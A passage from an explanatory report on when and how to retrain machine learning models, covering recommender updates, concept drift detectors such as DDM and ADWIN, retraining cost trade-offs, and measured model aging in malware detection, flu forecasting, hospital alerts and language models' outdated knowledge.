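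New items are an obvious source of gains from updating, since a recommender with one row per item has no row for a book published yesterday. In *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems*, Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre (2025) simulated new items using two years of five-star book ratings from Goodreads. They gave half of the books in the second year new identifiers, so the algorithms treated them as new. They then trained one model on the first year and another on both years. For each year, they held back one book per user and measured the hit rate, the share of users whose held-back book appeared among the model's top 20 recommendations.

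They used four hit rates to calculate two scores:

Plasticity = (retrained model's hit rate on year two) − (old model's hit rate on year two)

Stability = 1 − (old model's hit rate on year one − retrained model's hit rate on year one)

Plasticity measures how much the model improves on the new data, and stability falls below 1 if retraining makes the model worse on the old data.

| Algorithm | Stability | Plasticity |
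|---|---|---|
| Recommending what similar users liked | 1.038 | 0.180 |
| Matrix factorization, which learns a list of numbers per user and book | 0.989 | 0.283 |
| A neural version of matrix factorization | 1.008 | 0.276 |

Two of the three algorithms scored above 1 for stability, so training on the second year also improved their predictions for the first, even though half the books had changed identity. However, the retrained models still had the first year in their training data, so they were less likely to forget it than an incrementally trained model would be. Lavoura and colleagues also caution that their artificial change may have had less effect than they expected. Renaming a book doesn't change anyone's taste, so the test provides little evidence about changing preferences.

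Language models may need less retraining to handle new items. In *Continual Low-Rank Adapters for LLM-based Generative Recommender Systems*, Yoo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained recommenders on early Amazon reviews and then updated them on later ones. For books, ordinary updating raised a conventional recommender's average score more than fivefold, from 0.0041 to 0.0218. A small language model started much higher, at 0.0235, and rose to 0.0414. For films and television, the conventional model's score quadrupled, while the language model's rose by only 6%. For musical instruments, both scores rose by less than a fifth.

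One possible reason is that the language model represents each product with a code derived from its title and description, so it has some information about a product nobody has reviewed, while the conventional model has to learn about that product from users' actions. Yoo and colleagues suggest another possible reason, that a separate row for each user helps the conventional model follow changing tastes. Their comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

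### Why forgetting can help

Developers of language models treat catastrophic forgetting as a defect, because a model that learns chemistry should still be able to do arithmetic. A recommender only has to predict what people will want next, and a customer's past purchases of baby clothes don't help with that if the child is now eight. But some old preferences, such as loyalty to a brand, last for years, so forgetting everything would make the predictions worse.

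Yoo and colleagues tested this with LoRA, whose added weights are called an adapter. The simplest method keeps training a single adapter on each new block of reviews. Another method trains a new adapter on each block, freezes it, and adds all the adapters together. With the musical instrument reviews in their natural order, the second method scored 27% lower than the single adapter. When the researchers instead assigned different users to each block, it scored only 8% lower. Adding old adapters lowered the score much more when the same people came back with newer preferences, which is evidence that changing tastes are part of the reason to update.

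Their own method, PESO, uses a single adapter but penalizes it for moving away from its previous weights. In the simplest mathematical version, each independent direction of change follows this rule:

new value = [*s*/(*s* + λ)] × (best value for the new data) + [λ/(*s* + λ)] × (old value)

Here *s* measures how strongly the new data supports a change in that direction, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is 2 and *s* is 8, the weights move 80% of the way to the value that best fits the new data. If *s* is 0.5, they move 20% of the way. A preference that doesn't appear in this month's data therefore stays mostly intact, while strong new evidence overrides an old preference. PESO uses a more elaborate measure of the distance between old and new weights, but for small changes it behaves much like this rule.

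The researchers also scored the methods on users returning after an absence and on new users. The score is higher when the right product is closer to the top of the list.

| Method | Returning users | New users |
|---|---|---|
| Single adapter | 0.0154 | 0.0116 |
| Frozen adapters added together | 0.0164 | 0.0101 |
| PESO | 0.0170 | 0.0122 |

The single adapter had lost information that was still useful for returning users, and the frozen adapters interfered with learning about new users. PESO did best on both groups, but its overall advantage was modest. For books, it put the right product in the top five exactly as often as the single adapter did.

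### Updates that make a model worse

Updating a model on new data can make it worse. On the musical instrument reviews, Yoo and colleagues tried twelve variants that combined old adapters with new ones, and eight did worse than a model that was never updated. The single adapter, trained on the same reviews, raised the top-five hit rate from 1.66% to 1.81%, so the data didn't cause the worse results.

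*Trinity* (2026) describes a recommender for people new to part of a service, who behave erratically. Its engineers found that some days' data made the live model worse. They now replace the current model with each day's candidate only if the candidate has a higher AUC and keeps the ratio of actual to predicted clicks within a small tolerance. This gives up some freshness to avoid bad updates, but the checks can only catch damage that shows up in click predictions.

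### What short accuracy tests miss

A model can predict clicks more accurately without making its recommendations better for people. If a misleading headline attracts clicks, a model that updates every few minutes will learn to promote it sooner. A replay can't show how users would react to a new model's recommendations, because it only contains their responses to what the old system showed them. Financial benefits are uncertain for the same reason. Yu and colleagues project that LiveUpdate could raise revenue by 1.6% to 4.1%, but they calculated this by applying other companies' results to their own AUC gains and didn't measure revenue in a live test.

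A live test records people's reactions, but a week or ten days may be too short for them to get bored or stop trusting the recommendations. The published results from ByteDance's seven-day test cover only AUC. *AIGQ* reports that 3.73% more users returned within seven days, but this is again the effect of the whole system, not of daily updates alone. Ploshkin and colleagues ran a reverse test a month after launch, which confirmed the benefits of their new model, but it didn't compare update schedules either.

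A model's average AUC can also rise while its recommendations get worse for a small group. Yoo, Kang and Tong (2025) warn in *Continual Recommender Systems* that fairness between groups of users or items can get worse over time, through feedback loops or because the system collects more data on some groups than on others.

Short tests are also unlikely to include rare failures. If corrupt data reaches the training system twice a year, a one-week test has only about a 4% chance of including such an event, even if the model is updated every minute, or about 10,000 times in the week. The measured gain from frequent updates will therefore usually leave out the damage from the worst updates.

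## Theory of drift and of when to retrain

How much an update helps depends on what has changed since the last one. A model learns from pairs of an input *x* and a label *y*, and the probability of any pair splits into two parts:

*P*(*x*, *y*) = *P*(*x*) × *P*(*y* | *x*)

*P*(*x*) is how often an input occurs, and *P*(*y* | *x*) is how likely a label is given the input. For a spam filter, *x* is the content of an email and *y* is whether it is spam.

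### Two ways for email to change

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 emails a company receives mention an invoice, and 20 of those 100 are spam. At the end of the financial year, 300 of every 1,000 mention an invoice, and 60 of those 300 are spam. *P*(*x*) has changed, but one in five emails that mention an invoice is still spam, so the spam filter's old estimate is still right. Suppose instead that 100 of every 1,000 emails still mention an invoice, but 60 of those 100 are spam because criminals have started sending fake bills. *P*(*x*) is the same, but *P*(*y* | *x*) has risen from 20% to 60%, so the old estimate is far too low.

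Only the fake bills are concept drift in the sense used so far. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) calls this "real" concept drift and uses "virtual drift" for a change in *P*(*x*). Real drift can happen without an attacker. For example, people may get tired of a newsletter they once wanted and start marking it as spam, even though its text hasn't changed.

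The distinction is less clear in practice. A filter trained on English email may do badly when the company opens an office in Lisbon because it never learned how Portuguese text relates to spam, even if that relation has not changed. A change in the proportion of email that is spam also affects both parts of the formula. If a phrase appears in 10% of spam and 1% of other email, and half of all email is spam, a message with that phrase is spam 91% of the time. If spam falls to a fifth of all email, the figure drops to 71%, even if the phrase's frequency in each group stays the same.

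### Sudden, gradual and recurring drift

Drift is sudden when one relation replaces another at a single moment, as when a factory swaps a sensor for one with a different calibration. Almost everything the model learned about the old sensor is then misleading, and training on the old data does more harm than good.

In gradual drift, the old and new relations alternate for a while. Gama and colleagues give the example of someone whose interest moves from houses to holiday homes but who keeps returning to news about houses. When a sensor slowly wears out, its readings instead pass through many intermediate states, which Gama and colleagues call incremental drift. In the formal account in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026), two processes generate the data during gradual drift, while a single process changes slightly at each step during incremental drift. *Learner-based Concept Drift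 Detection* (2026) notes that some researchers use "gradual" for both.

In recurring drift, an earlier relation returns. *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025) gives the example of fraud patterns that return every Black Friday. An operator who deleted last November's model has to train a new one on the same patterns, so some systems store old models and reactivate them.

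A single strange day isn't drift, and retraining on its data can make the model worse. Any method for detecting drift therefore has to distinguish lasting change from noise.

### Watching the inputs

Inputs are available immediately, while labels may take weeks to arrive. An operator can compare today's inputs with the training data and retrain when they differ, but the comparison would miss the fake bills if they looked like ordinary invoices. So the methods that Gama and colleagues survey for real drift mostly rely on feedback about the model's predictions.

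Input monitoring can also raise an alarm over a harmless change. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, examined a public fraud dataset with 590,000 transactions and 428 inputs. A standard statistical test found that 190 inputs had shifted between the first and second halves of the data. At the strict threshold Dasari used, chance alone would have produced fewer than one such result, so the shifts were real, but they caused no consistent loss of accuracy. With so many transactions, a test can detect differences far too small to affect predictions, and many inputs may matter little to the model.

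### The Drift Detection Method

Another approach is to monitor the model's errors. In the Drift Detection Method, or DDM, which Gama, Medas and colleagues introduced in *Learning with Drift Detection*, the system keeps a running error rate. After *i* labeled examples, *pᵢ* is the share that the model got wrong, and its standard deviation is

*sᵢ* = √(*pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)/*i*)

The system remembers the values of *p* and *s* from the moment when their sum was lowest, and calls them *p*ₘᵢₙ and *s*ₘᵢₙ. Two thresholds follow:

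Warning: *pᵢ* + *sᵢ* ≥ *p*ₘᵢₙ + 2*s*ₘᵢₙ

Drift: *pᵢ* + *sᵢ* ≥ *p*ₘᵢₙ + 3*s*ₘᵢₙ

At the warning level, the system starts saving examples. At the drift level, it discards the model and trains a new one on the saved examples. If the error rate falls back after a warning, the system treats the warning as a false alarm and keeps the model.

Suppose the lowest point came after 1,000 examples, when the error rate was 10%. Then *s*ₘᵢₙ is about 0.95 percentage points, the warning level is 11.90% and the drift level is 12.85%. If the model now starts getting 30% of new examples wrong, *p* + *s* reaches the warning level after about 50 examples and the drift level after about 104. The replacement model therefore starts with only about 55 examples. If the same jump came after 10,000 examples, reaching the drift level would take about 308, because *p* averages over the model's whole history and the longer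 record of low error dilutes the new errors.

Gama, Medas and colleagues describe the thresholds as 95% and 99% confidence levels, using an approximation that needs more than 30 examples. Those percentages apply to a single check. DDM repeats the check after every example and compares each result with the best point so far, so the chance of a false alarm somewhere in a long stream is much higher than 1%. The method has no formal limit on that chance.

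DDM still did well in their tests. On one artificial dataset with a sudden reversal, it cut a neural network's final error rate from 48.9% to 1.9%. On a dataset with gradual drift, it halved a decision tree's error but barely helped the neural network, whose error fell from 23.3% to 22.5%. It raised no alarm on census data, which was collected at a single point in time and so had no drift.

### ADWIN

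ADWIN, short for "adaptive sliding window", does have a formal guarantee. Its window holds the model's most recent results, with a 1 for each error and a 0 for each correct prediction. After each new result, the algorithm tries different ways of cutting the window into an older part with *n*₀ results and a newer part with *n*₁. It drops the older part if the two error rates differ by more than

ε = √[(1/2*m*) × ln(4*n*/δ)]

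Here *n* is the total number of results in the window, and *m* is 1/(1/*n*₀ + 1/*n*₁). The operator chooses δ, the acceptable risk of a false alarm at each step. The survey by Gama and colleagues prints *m* with a 2 in the numerator, but that makes ε too small for the guarantee. The guarantee depends on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent values is likely to fall from its true mean.

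If the true error rate is constant throughout the window, the probability that ADWIN drops anything at a given step is at most δ. If the true error rates of the older and newer parts of the window differ by more than 2ε, ADWIN drops the older part with probability at least 1 − δ. When nothing changes, the window grows and ADWIN can detect smaller differences.

This caution makes ADWIN less sensitive to small rises in the error rate. With 1,000 results in each part and δ at 0.002, ε is 12.3 percentage points, so an error rate of 10% has to rise to more than 22.3% before ADWIN reacts. With 10,000 results in each part, a rise of 4.2 points is enough. DDM's drift level in the earlier example was less than three points above the lowest error rate.

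The guarantee also depends on errors being independent. On the fraud data, Dasari found that ADWIN used all its allowed retrains on false alarms in 51 of 54 trial configurations. Dasari attributes this to the rarity of fraud (3.5% of transactions), which made the errors volatile. Another possible reason is that fraud comes in bursts, as when a thief uses one stolen card many times, and errors within a burst aren't independent.

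### What late labels do to the alarms

Neither detector can use a prediction until its label arrives. A lender that predicts bankruptcy within a year has to wait a year to find out whether it was right. If the relation changes in January, DDM may need only about a hundred cases to detect the change, but their labels won't be complete until the following January. ADWIN's limit on false alarms still holds for the labeled results, but it doesn't restrict how old those results can be.

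Measured error rates can also mislead when some labels arrive later than others. If a bank treats every payment as legitimate until a customer complains, fraud that the model missed counts at first as a correct prediction, so the measured error rate stays low when the model starts to fail. The bank could instead count only payments with a confirmed outcome, but if it confirms fraud sooner than it confirms honest payments, the results no longer represent all payments. Input monitoring does not require waiting for labels, so it is worth using alongside an error detector despite its false alarms.

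### The price of an update

Even when an alarm correctly signals a change, retraining may not be worth the money. *Towards cost-sensitive adaptation* (Žliobaitė, Budka and Stahl, 2015) treats each update as an investment. It describes a chemical plant whose sensors send readings every second. A model that learned from each reading would make about 30 million updates a year, although the changes that matter, such as a new supplier or a replaced sensor, might happen only about once a year.

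They divide the gain from an update by its cost. To measure the gain, the operator keeps the old model running next to the new one and compares their losses on the same predictions. The cost includes computing, delayed predictions, data transfer and labels, which in a chemical plant often come from manual laboratory work. It also includes staying ready to update, such as by storing recent data and running a detector, even when no update follows.

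This comparison comes after the event. To choose a schedule in advance, an operator needs an estimate of how quickly the loss will grow. Suppose a newly trained model loses nothing, and the daily loss then grows by *a* for each day since retraining. Over *T* days the loss adds up to *aT*²/2. Adding the cost of one retraining, *c*, and dividing by *T* gives the average daily cost:

*c*/*T* + *aT*/2

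Long intervals make the first term small and the second large. The total is lowest where its slope, −*c*/*T*² + *a*/2, is zero, so the best interval is

*T* = √(2*c*/*a*)

If retraining costs $1,000 and the daily loss grows by $20 a day, the best interval between retrainings is 10 days. Retraining and staleness then each cost $100 a day on average.

| Interval | Retraining, per day | Staleness, per day | Total |
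|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $1,000 | $10 | $1,010 |
| 5 days | $200 | $50 | $250 |
| 10 days | $100 | $100 | $200 |
| 20 days | $50 | $200 | $250 |
| 30 days | $33 | $300 | $333 |

Retraining at half or twice the ideal interval raises the total by only a quarter, so rough estimates of *a* and *c* are often good enough. Because of the square root, retraining ten times as often makes sense only if an update becomes a hundred times cheaper or the loss grows a hundred times faster. Incremental training is one way to make updates cheaper.

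Label delay adds a cost that no retraining schedule can remove. If labels arrive 30 days late, even a new model is trained on month-old outcomes. Under the same assumptions, it starts out losing $600 a day, three times the $200 that the operator can influence by choosing the retraining interval.

### Where the formula breaks down

The loss may level off, say at $150 a day, perhaps because staff fall back on simple rules when the model becomes useless. Never retraining then costs $150 a day in the long run, which is less than the $200 a day for the ten-day schedule. With recurring drift, the loss can fall without retraining when an old pattern returns. Retraining may also fail to reset the loss to zero, or may make the model worse, as it sometimes did for Trinity.

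Sudden drift breaks the assumption of steady growth, and this favors alarms over a fixed schedule. Suppose a sudden change happens every 50 days on average, at unpredictable times, and costs $1,000 a day until the next retraining. On a ten-day schedule, each change does damage for five days on average, so damage and retraining together again cost $200 a day. If an alarm always came two days after a change, and never at any other time, the operator would pay for one retraining and two days of damage every 50 days on average, which comes to $3,000, or $60 a day.

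The advantage disappears if the alarm takes nine days, or if the two-day alarm also goes off falsely about once a week. The advantage also depends on having enough data from after the change to train a good replacement. The choice between schedules and alarms therefore depends mostly on how good the detector is.

### Schedules against alarms

Gama and colleagues call scheduled updating "blind" because it forgets old data at the same rate whether or not anything has changed, and they list slow reaction as its main weakness. Dasari's results are less favorable to alarms. They come from 3,933 runs with a simple linear model on artificial data, network-intrusion records and loan defaults.

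In the artificial data, the relation changed halfway through a stream of 10,000 examples. Each policy could retrain at most 5, 10 or 20 times. In the main runs, a new model took 11 to 520 examples to go live. One policy retrained at regular intervals, another when the recent error rate passed 27%, and a third when ADWIN signaled a change. Dasari's "gradual" drift moved smoothly from the old relation to the new one, so in stricter terminology it was incremental drift. The table gives accuracy after the change for models that stayed frozen between retrains.

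| Policy | Sudden | Gradual | Recurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The threshold policy often retrained too early. The normal error rate was about 24%, so random variation often pushed it past the 27% threshold, and the policy used between 66% and 77% of its retrains before the change had happened. ADWIN retrained too rarely during gradual drift, using only 30% of its allowance, because the error rate never rose sharply enough to trigger it. Under recurring drift, the alarms did better than a fixed schedule, which matches the switches only by luck, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

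A slow pipeline unexpectedly raised the threshold policy's accuracy after a sudden change from 49.3% to 71.7%. No retraining could start while another was in progress, which kept the policy from wasting its allowance of retrains early. The same rule made the regular schedule skip half of its planned retrains when they were 500 examples apart and a new model took 520 examples to go live.

The schedule succeeds partly because the number of retrains is strictly limited. A schedule that spreads 20 retrains evenly over the stream will still have about half of them left when the change comes at the midpoint. However, a company that had wasted this month's retrains on false alarms would probably pay for another after a serious failure.

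The choice of policy hardly mattered when the model also learned from every example as it arrived. On the artificial data, the three policies then scored between 77.1% and 77.2%, and a model that was never fully retrained scored 77.4%. This strongly supports online learning in the conditions that Dasari tested, but those conditions were favorable. The model was linear, every label arrived immediately, and no labels came from an attacker.

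### Policies that take cost into account

An alarm with a fixed threshold goes off at the same point whether retraining costs $10 or $10 million. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) instead weighs the estimated cost of keeping an old model against the cost of a new one. Its method, CARA, uses past data to choose a threshold for that estimated cost, a threshold for its running total, or a regular interval for retraining.

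Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, object that CARA assumes the data hardly changes and doesn't learn from results after deployment. They define the total cost over *T* periods as

α × (number of retrains) + (sum of the error rates in each period)

where α is the cost of retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in one period wrong. They also prove that the best schedule never has more than *T* − √(α/*L*) retrains, where *L* is the most that one extra period of training data can change the error rate. If there are eight periods ahead, α is 0.9 and *L* is one percentage point, the limit is below zero and the operator should keep the old model throughout.

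Their own method, UPF, forecasts the error rates of the current model and of models not yet trained. It fits a simple regression to the results of a few earlier models, with inputs such as the gap between training and use. It then estimates the total cost with and without retraining, and compares the two using pessimistic forecasts that each total has only a 5% chance of exceeding. The table shows results on Australian electricity prices, alongside the best schedule possible with perfect knowledge of the future.

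| Policy | Retrains if expensive (α = 0.9) | Total cost | Retrains if cheap (α = 0.1) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |
| CARA | 0.0 | 2.78 | 0.3 | 2.73 |
| UPF | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| Perfect knowledge | 0.0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |

ADWIN retrained equally often at both prices because it doesn't take price as an input. UPF correctly retrained more often when retraining was cheap, but still less than half as often as the ideal schedule. Its lead over CARA when retraining was expensive may be noise. Neither CARA nor the ideal schedule retrained in that case, yet their costs differ by 0.10, which is more than the gap between CARA and UPF. Across a range of prices, UPF had the lowest average cost on six of seven datasets, and CARA narrowly beat it on the other.

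A policy can also learn by trial and error when to retrain a model. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (Valli V and Ji, 2026) trained one to choose between waiting and updating a model that predicts flight delays. The policy's reward rose with the model's performance and fell with the time each update took. It updated the model in 1.6% of decision periods, compared with 9.9% for a fixed schedule, and the model's F1 score was higher, at 0.21 against 0.17. F1 combines the share of delayed flights that the model correctly predicts with the share of its delay predictions that are correct.

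Valli V and Ji also held labels back by up to ten batches of 200 flights, and the policy remained stable. But the flight model was barely better than guessing. About 17.5% of flights were late, so predicting a delay for every flight would give an F1 score of about 0.30, higher than any policy achieved. When labels were held back longest, the policy made fewer updates and the score rose slightly, which suggests that the updates helped little even when labels arrived on time.

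## Measurements of how models lose accuracy over time

The formula for the best retraining interval assumes that a model's loss grows by the same amount every day. Researchers have measured how models decline on data covering months or years, and the decline is rarely that steady.

### Aging on quiet data

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, looked for loss of accuracy over time in models whose data had not changed dramatically. Their 32 datasets covered flight delays at 15 US airports, closing prices of 11 stocks, patient delays at four outpatient facilities, and the temperature and humidity in Basel. They tested four common types of model on each dataset: ridge regression (a linear model), a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and a neural network.

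The researchers simulated 20,000 launches for each of the 128 combinations. Each simulation picked a random launch date, trained the model on data from the year before that date, and tested it on data from a random number of days later. The researchers then divided the later error by the error at launch. They used mean squared error, so a ratio of 2 means a typical miss is about 40% larger than when the model was new.

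Accuracy declined in 91% of the combinations. In some, the error grew slowly and occasionally shrank again. In others, the model worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly. On one weather dataset, a neural network was accurate for about a year before its errors rose sharply, while ridge regression stayed accurate for several years on the same data. An operator watching the neural network for its first ten months would have had no reason to plan a retraining.

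Some models kept a low median error while their worst errors grew, so an average would have hidden the problem. Other models had errors that rose at the same time each year. A neural network trained on only three months of weather data had higher seasonal peaks in its error than one trained on a full year, which is a reason not to always train on just the newest data.

The 91% figure isn't an estimate of the share of production models that lose accuracy over time, because Vela and colleagues chose datasets without gaps or abrupt changes and models that predicted well at launch. They also give no numerical cutoff for counting a model-dataset pair as degraded. The 32 datasets overlap in what they measure, since a storm can delay flights at several airports and a market fall affects most stocks, so the number of independent cases is closer to four than to 32.

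Vela and colleagues argue that aging is separate from concept drift, partly because launching models at random dates reduces the influence of any particular change in the data. But random dates don't remove the effect of steady drift. If flight schedules change a little every year, a two-year-old model will be further out of date than a one-year-old model, whenever each was trained. The contrast between the two weather models is better evidence, because it shows that the type of model matters as well as the data. The study doesn't establish the cause, but one possible reason is that a neural network can behave erratically on inputs outside the range it was trained on.

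When the researchers retrained a model of patient waiting times on data from successive three-month periods, a patient's age or gender could raise the predicted wait in one period, lower it in another and make no difference in a third. A fairness check on the first version would therefore be weak evidence that later versions were fair.

### How a random split hides aging

Many published accuracy figures don't measure how a model's accuracy declines over time, because researchers shuffle their data before splitting it into training and test sets. The model then trains on examples from the same months it is tested on.

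Shuffling is especially misleading for malware, which comes in families of near-copies. A random split usually puts at least one member of each family in the training set, whereas a real filter has to detect families that didn't exist when it was trained. In *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) measured the difference with 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about a tenth of them malicious. Drebin, a well-known linear detector, had an F1 score of 0.85 with a random split. When they trained it on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the following four years, the score was 0.47. The score of DeepDrebin, a neural network using the same inputs, fell from 0.84 to 0.36.

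Drebin's average monthly score was 0.72 in the first year after training, 0.51 in the second, and 0.39 in both the third and the fourth. During the fourth year, it rose to 0.55 in one quarter and fell to 0.14 in the next.

An earlier version of the study, *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018), covered three years and 129,000 apps, and in it the neural network seemed to lose accuracy more slowly than the older methods. In the later four-year test, the neural network was clearly ahead only in the second year, and over the whole period it did no better than Drebin.

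Monthly retraining recovered much of the lost accuracy, but it required new labels. Kan and colleagues compared retraining on every new app with retraining on only the apps the detector classified with the least confidence.

| Apps labeled each month | Labels over four years | Drebin, average F1 | DeepDrebin, average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 1% | 1,993 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 5% | 10,052 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
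| 25% | 50,355 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| All | 201,490 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Labeling 1% of the apps, about 42 a month, gave Drebin nearly half the benefit of labeling them all. Kan and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can examine 80 apps a day, so labeling all of them would take more than 50 days of work each month. The test set left out apps that only a few antivirus programs flagged, so it probably omitted many of the hardest cases.

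Some other models lost much less accuracy over time. A detector of malicious PDF files averaged 0.97 over ten weeks without an update, and one for Windows programs averaged 0.80 over 21 months. Ten weeks may be too short to show a decline.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, used Google searches to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor about flu-like illness. Official figures from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) took about two weeks longer. The service missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and Google revised the model that autumn. In the winter of 2012–13, the model's estimates reached more than double the official figure.

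*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that the revised model's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. It gave two main reasons. Google had picked its search terms from 50 million candidates by matching them to only 1,152 data points, so some terms fitted by coincidence or because they were popular in winter. Google had also kept changing its search engine. When it began suggesting related searches and possible diagnoses, people may have made more flu-related searches without being any sicker.

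Retraining every few years didn't solve this. Google revised the model again in 2013, but Lazer and colleagues found that its estimates for the next flu season were still too high. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015. The labels needed to correct the error had always been available within weeks, in CDC reports. In tests on past data, Lazer and colleagues got better estimates by combining the latest reports with the search data and recalibrating continually. Even a forecast based only on three-week-old CDC figures beat Google's model.

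### The start of the pandemic

In March 2020 the data changed suddenly for almost everyone running a model. Instacart, a grocery delivery company, used a model to predict whether items would be in stock. Fortune reported that June that the model's accuracy had dropped from 93% to 61% as people stockpiled. Instacart shortened the model's training window from several weeks of purchases to about ten days. Retraining made sense because labels arrived quickly, with shoppers finding out within hours whether an item had sold out. But the shorter window left the model with less data, and a model fitted to panic buying would go out of date once the panic ended.

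Many US hospitals used a model from the software company Epic to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found that daily alerts rose by 43% around the arrival of the first COVID-19 patients, although the number of people in hospital fell by 35%. Some COVID-19 patients were in real danger of sepsis, so the increase doesn't measure false alarms. But the University of Michigan's hospital judged so many alerts to be spurious that it turned them off in April 2020. Retraining wasn't immediately possible because nobody yet had enough confirmed outcomes for patients with the new disease.

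### Factories and connected devices

Factories often keep making old products alongside new ones. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) used five years of maintenance data from the German engineering company Bosch, covering 25 product configurations. Each new configuration requires a model update, but the model must remain accurate for earlier configurations still in production. The machines often produce too much sensor data to store it all and retrain the model on it.

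The study compared continual-learning methods, which are designed to limit forgetting, with baselines that included ordinary fine-tuning, online learning and a separate model for each configuration. The continual-learning methods predicted better and cut indicators of maintenance cost by more than 40% relative to the baselines. Because the study compared ways of updating, it doesn't show how fast a model left without updates would have declined, but it does show that the choice of method can matter a great deal when updating is unavoidable.

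*Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling* (2026) tested a classifier that recognizes household gadgets by their network traffic, leaving it unchanged and scoring it every week through 2022 and 2023. The classifier's average score began to fall around the middle of 2022, with partial recoveries along the way. It got worse at recognizing a Google Nest Mini speaker, but its performance hardly changed for several other devices. Retraining on newly labeled traffic was an effective remedy for the decline.

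*Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about models that forecast demand for computing capacity. Models retrained only after the data changed were usually about as accurate as those retrained on a schedule, which implies that many scheduled runs added little accuracy. When the data changed rapidly, the models retrained on a schedule were more accurate.

### Language models and changing facts

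A language model's answers can become wrong even if its weights stay the same. People usually measure a model's age from its training cutoff, the date when its training text ends. Developers don't always publish this date, so *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) estimates it by testing a model on recent events.

However, a model's knowledge doesn't stop neatly at its training cutoff. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about medical guidelines that had changed. Each question offered the current recommendation, the outdated one, two wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, chose the current recommendation 71% of the time and the outdated one 15% of the time.

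All the models Guan and colleagues tested did worse on more recent guidelines, and accuracy fell roughly linearly, without a sudden drop at the training cutoff. They suggest that new guidelines appear in fewer training documents, while older ones have had years to accumulate citations. If so, a later cutoff will help less than one might expect, because the newest guidelines will still have the least text about them. Search tools weren't a reliable substitute either, since their effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of about 3% to a gain of about 14%.

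These results compare accuracy on guidelines from different years, all tested on the same day, so they don't show how a single model declines over time. Recent guidelines might also be harder for some other reason. But *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a study of legal questions, describes earlier experiments in which performance fell as the test material moved further past the training period. In some of that work, newer models were more capable overall but often declined faster on questions about the future, though a model that starts out knowing more current facts also has more accuracy to lose.

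An ad model's errors reveal within hours that it is aging, but an outdated answer from a language model looks like any other answer. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, asked six small models 3,511 questions about people and companies in roles that change hands, such as heads of government and football coaches. Llama 2, for instance, named Thomas Tuchel as the 2026 coach of Paris Saint-Germain, though he had left before the model's cutoff in September 2022.

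Elbadry and colleagues tested six models and found that measures of confidence and consistency were near chance at detecting facts that had changed since the models' training cutoffs, with an AUC between 49% and 56%. A simple classifier that read the models' internal activity reached 80% to 93%. In a simulation where an operator could check only a fifth of the answers, the classifier found 63% of the stale facts, compared with 45% for a measure of the model's uncertainty. However, the classifier had to be trained on facts whose later history was already known. The models' cutoffs were also no later than June 2024, so the result may not carry over to current frontier models.

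### Real change or faulty data

The way data is collected can also make a model's score fall. The Windows malware detector got worse at the start of 2018, but the dataset's creators had deliberately added harder-to-detect malware to the 2018 portion. That choice caused some of the apparent aging.

Sensor data can be similarly ambiguous. *Long Horizon Transformer Quantile Fault Prediction for Multi Site Industrial Predictive Maintenance* (2026) describes a model that predicts faults in 72 machines at nine sites. A warning sign in its data may come from a machine that is wearing out, a drifting sensor, or a change of material. The data cover two years at a single organization, and the paper contains no claims about how the model would age over a longer period.

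Longer industrial records exist, but companies seldom release them. *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (2026) includes an example from Airbnb based on monitoring data that the company can't make public, and its reproducible part uses artificial data. The published measurements therefore rely heavily on public sources such as weather stations, airports and app stores, where nobody can check whether a sudden drop in accuracy coincided with a broken data feed.

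The distinction matters because retraining is the wrong response to a fault. Suppose a sensor in a furnace starts reading ten degrees too high. The model's errors rise, an alarm goes off, and the operator retrains the model on the false readings. Accuracy recovers, but once a technician replaces the sensor, the retrained model makes errors that the old one would have avoided. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) proposes a policy that temporarily blocks retraining when the data appear corrupt, and lifts the block early if a quality check shows that the problem has cleared. In milder cases, an emergency override can allow retraining sooner, but only if accuracy has collapsed, labels are available, a minimum time has passed since the last rollback, and the data pass the check.

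## Theory and simulations of feedback loops

Retraining can preserve a mistake even when all the logged data is correct. A recommender gets feedback only on the items it shows, so its choices determine which of its errors the next round of training can correct.

### A wrong ranking that lasts

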